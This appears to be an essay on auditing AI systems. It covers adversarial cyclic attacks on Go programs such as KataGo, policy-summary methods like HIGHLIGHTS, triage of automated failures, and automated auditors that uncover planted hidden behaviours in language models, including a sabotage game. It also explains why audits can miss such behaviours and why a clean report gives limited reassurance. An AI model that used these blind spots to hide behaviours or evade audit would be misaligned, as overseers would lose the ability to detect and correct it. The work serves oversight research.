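Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker rarely beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, probably because it chooses moves as if every opponent would reply like KataGo, whereas a person can adapt the attack to each opponent. The idea is also simple enough to explain in a sentence, which makes it much more useful than a long list of winning moves with no explanation.

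Understanding a weakness also makes it easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues note that someone could learn an attack on a public program and use it against a closed one.

### Choosing which runs people watch

Watching every run takes too long, so policy summaries select short clips. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, picks moments when the choice of action matters most by the policy's own estimates:

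importance(s) = max over actions a of Q(s, a) − min over actions a of Q(s, a),

where Q is again the policy's estimate of future reward. According to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), earlier studies showed that these clips help people understand an agent's strategy.

User studies of such summaries have set people quite different tasks:

- *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether 82 people could work out an agent's abilities and limits from clips selected by different rules, such as the moments when the agent was most or least certain.
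- *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly sampled moments, and asked people what the agent prioritised.
- *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) showed people contrasting clips of two robots and asked which robot was better.
- *From Actions to Words* (2025) asked people to match text or video summaries to three agents, one goal-directed, one short-sighted and one random.
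- *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* had people look for faults in a motorway driving agent, using either HIGHLIGHTS or a tool that finds clips matching their own queries.

Only the last task resembles a search for hidden behaviour. Telling a purposeful agent from a random one is much easier than noticing one rare fault in an agent that usually does well, so success at the other tasks is weak evidence that summaries help people find faults.

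HIGHLIGHTS can also skip the most important moments, because it relies on the policy's own estimates of reward. During a cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until almost the last moment, so HIGHLIGHTS may rank its decisive mistakes as unimportant. A policy pretrained without a task has no reward estimates, so a tester could instead choose clips by harm or novelty and add some at random.

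### From thousands of failures to a readable sample

An automated search can easily produce more failures than anyone could watch. A tester can reduce them to a manageable number as follows:

1. **Remove duplicates.** Delete exact copies of a test case and keep a count of how many there were. Then group the remaining failures by what the policy did, because different starting states can lead to the same fault.
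2. **Reproduce each finding.** Run each test case again, perhaps 20 times, with fresh randomness. Set aside those that never fail again, but don't delete them, because a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20.
3. **Reduce the test case.** Take one example from each group and remove parts of it, such as a wall or an email. If the same behaviour still appears in repeated runs, leave the part out. What remains should be close to the cause.
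4. **Rank by severity and likelihood.** Multiply how often the situation arises in use, the chance of failure in that situation and the harm it would do.
5. **Pass on a readable sample.** Give reviewers several runs from each group, the reduced test case, the results of the reruns and, where possible, a run in which another policy succeeded.

Ranking failures by expected harm can reverse the order that failure counts suggest. Suppose a robot stumbles half the time in a situation that arises once in 1,000 runs, and always hits a person in one that arises once in 100,000. If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as a stumble, the expected harm per run is 20 times higher for the collision (0.01 against 0.0005, counting a stumble as 1). The tester has to use random tests or records of use to estimate how often each situation arises. Severe findings belong on the reviewers' list even if that estimate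 is little more than a guess.

Now suppose a search returns 6,000 failures and a reviewer needs five minutes to watch each one:

| Stage | Runs to watch | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failures | 6,000 | 500 hours |
| After deleting exact copies | 4,000 | 333 hours |
| After setting aside failures that never recur | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Five runs from each of 30 groups | 150 | 12.5 hours |

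Studying one reduced test case from each of 30 groups for half an hour adds 15 hours, and watching 100 failures drawn at random from all 3,000 adds about eight. The total is about 36 hours of human time instead of 500. Thirty groups is a cautious assumption, since the thousands of crashes that Kang and colleagues' fuzzers found in the walking robot formed at most about 16 groups on average. Rerunning 4,000 test cases 20 times each takes about 44 hours of computer time at two seconds per run, but about 400 hours in a simulator as slow as CARLA.

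The saving depends on the failures in each group having the same cause. If five failures in a group of 100 have a different cause, a reviewer who watches five runs at random will miss all of them 77% of the time. Also watching the five most unusual runs in each group would take another 12.5 hours and might catch them. The sabotage game is a good reason to do this, since the strangest transcripts contained much of the evidence that did not show up in the averages.

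### Wider oversight or false confidence?

Anthropic argues that the possible behaviours of current models are too many and too complex for researchers to test by hand. One of the company's 2025 agents held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though people had to review many suspicious transcripts. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. Another agent writes tests for a behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

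The cyclic attack is stronger evidence because people had apparently not found the weakness in years of public use. Automated auditors can also repeat an investigation from the same starting point, while people can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer.

The danger of false confidence comes mostly from clean reports. Suppose a fraction h of models have a hidden behaviour, an auditor detects it with probability d, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the behaviour is present is

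h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + 1 − h].

If the chance h that a model has a hidden behaviour is 10%, and the auditor catches one in three such models, as Petri did alone in the sabotage game, a clean report lowers that chance only to about 7%. With AuditBench's best tool, which succeeded in 58% of runs, it would fall to 4.5%. Both detection rates come from planted behaviours, so a clean report could lower the chance even less for natural ones.

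A clean report may also depend on what the auditor knew. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources, such as sample transcripts or a codebase, and concluded that the behaviour they elicit from a coding agent can depend on that context. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around one way of training the target can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. People may make this worse by stopping at the auditor's summary, much as the AuditBench investigator asked fewer questions of its own once it had Petri's output.

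There is much better evidence that automated tests find things for people to examine than that a clean result is reliable. Developers can therefore use the tests to decide where reviewers should look, but have little basis for cutting review time when the tests find nothing.

The benefit to reviewers is still hard to measure. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses a suitable design. Machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in a research paper that an AI agent wrote. All get the same paper and code, but only some can question an audit agent. One group had four people, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If three of four reviewers found an error with help and one of four found it without, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time.
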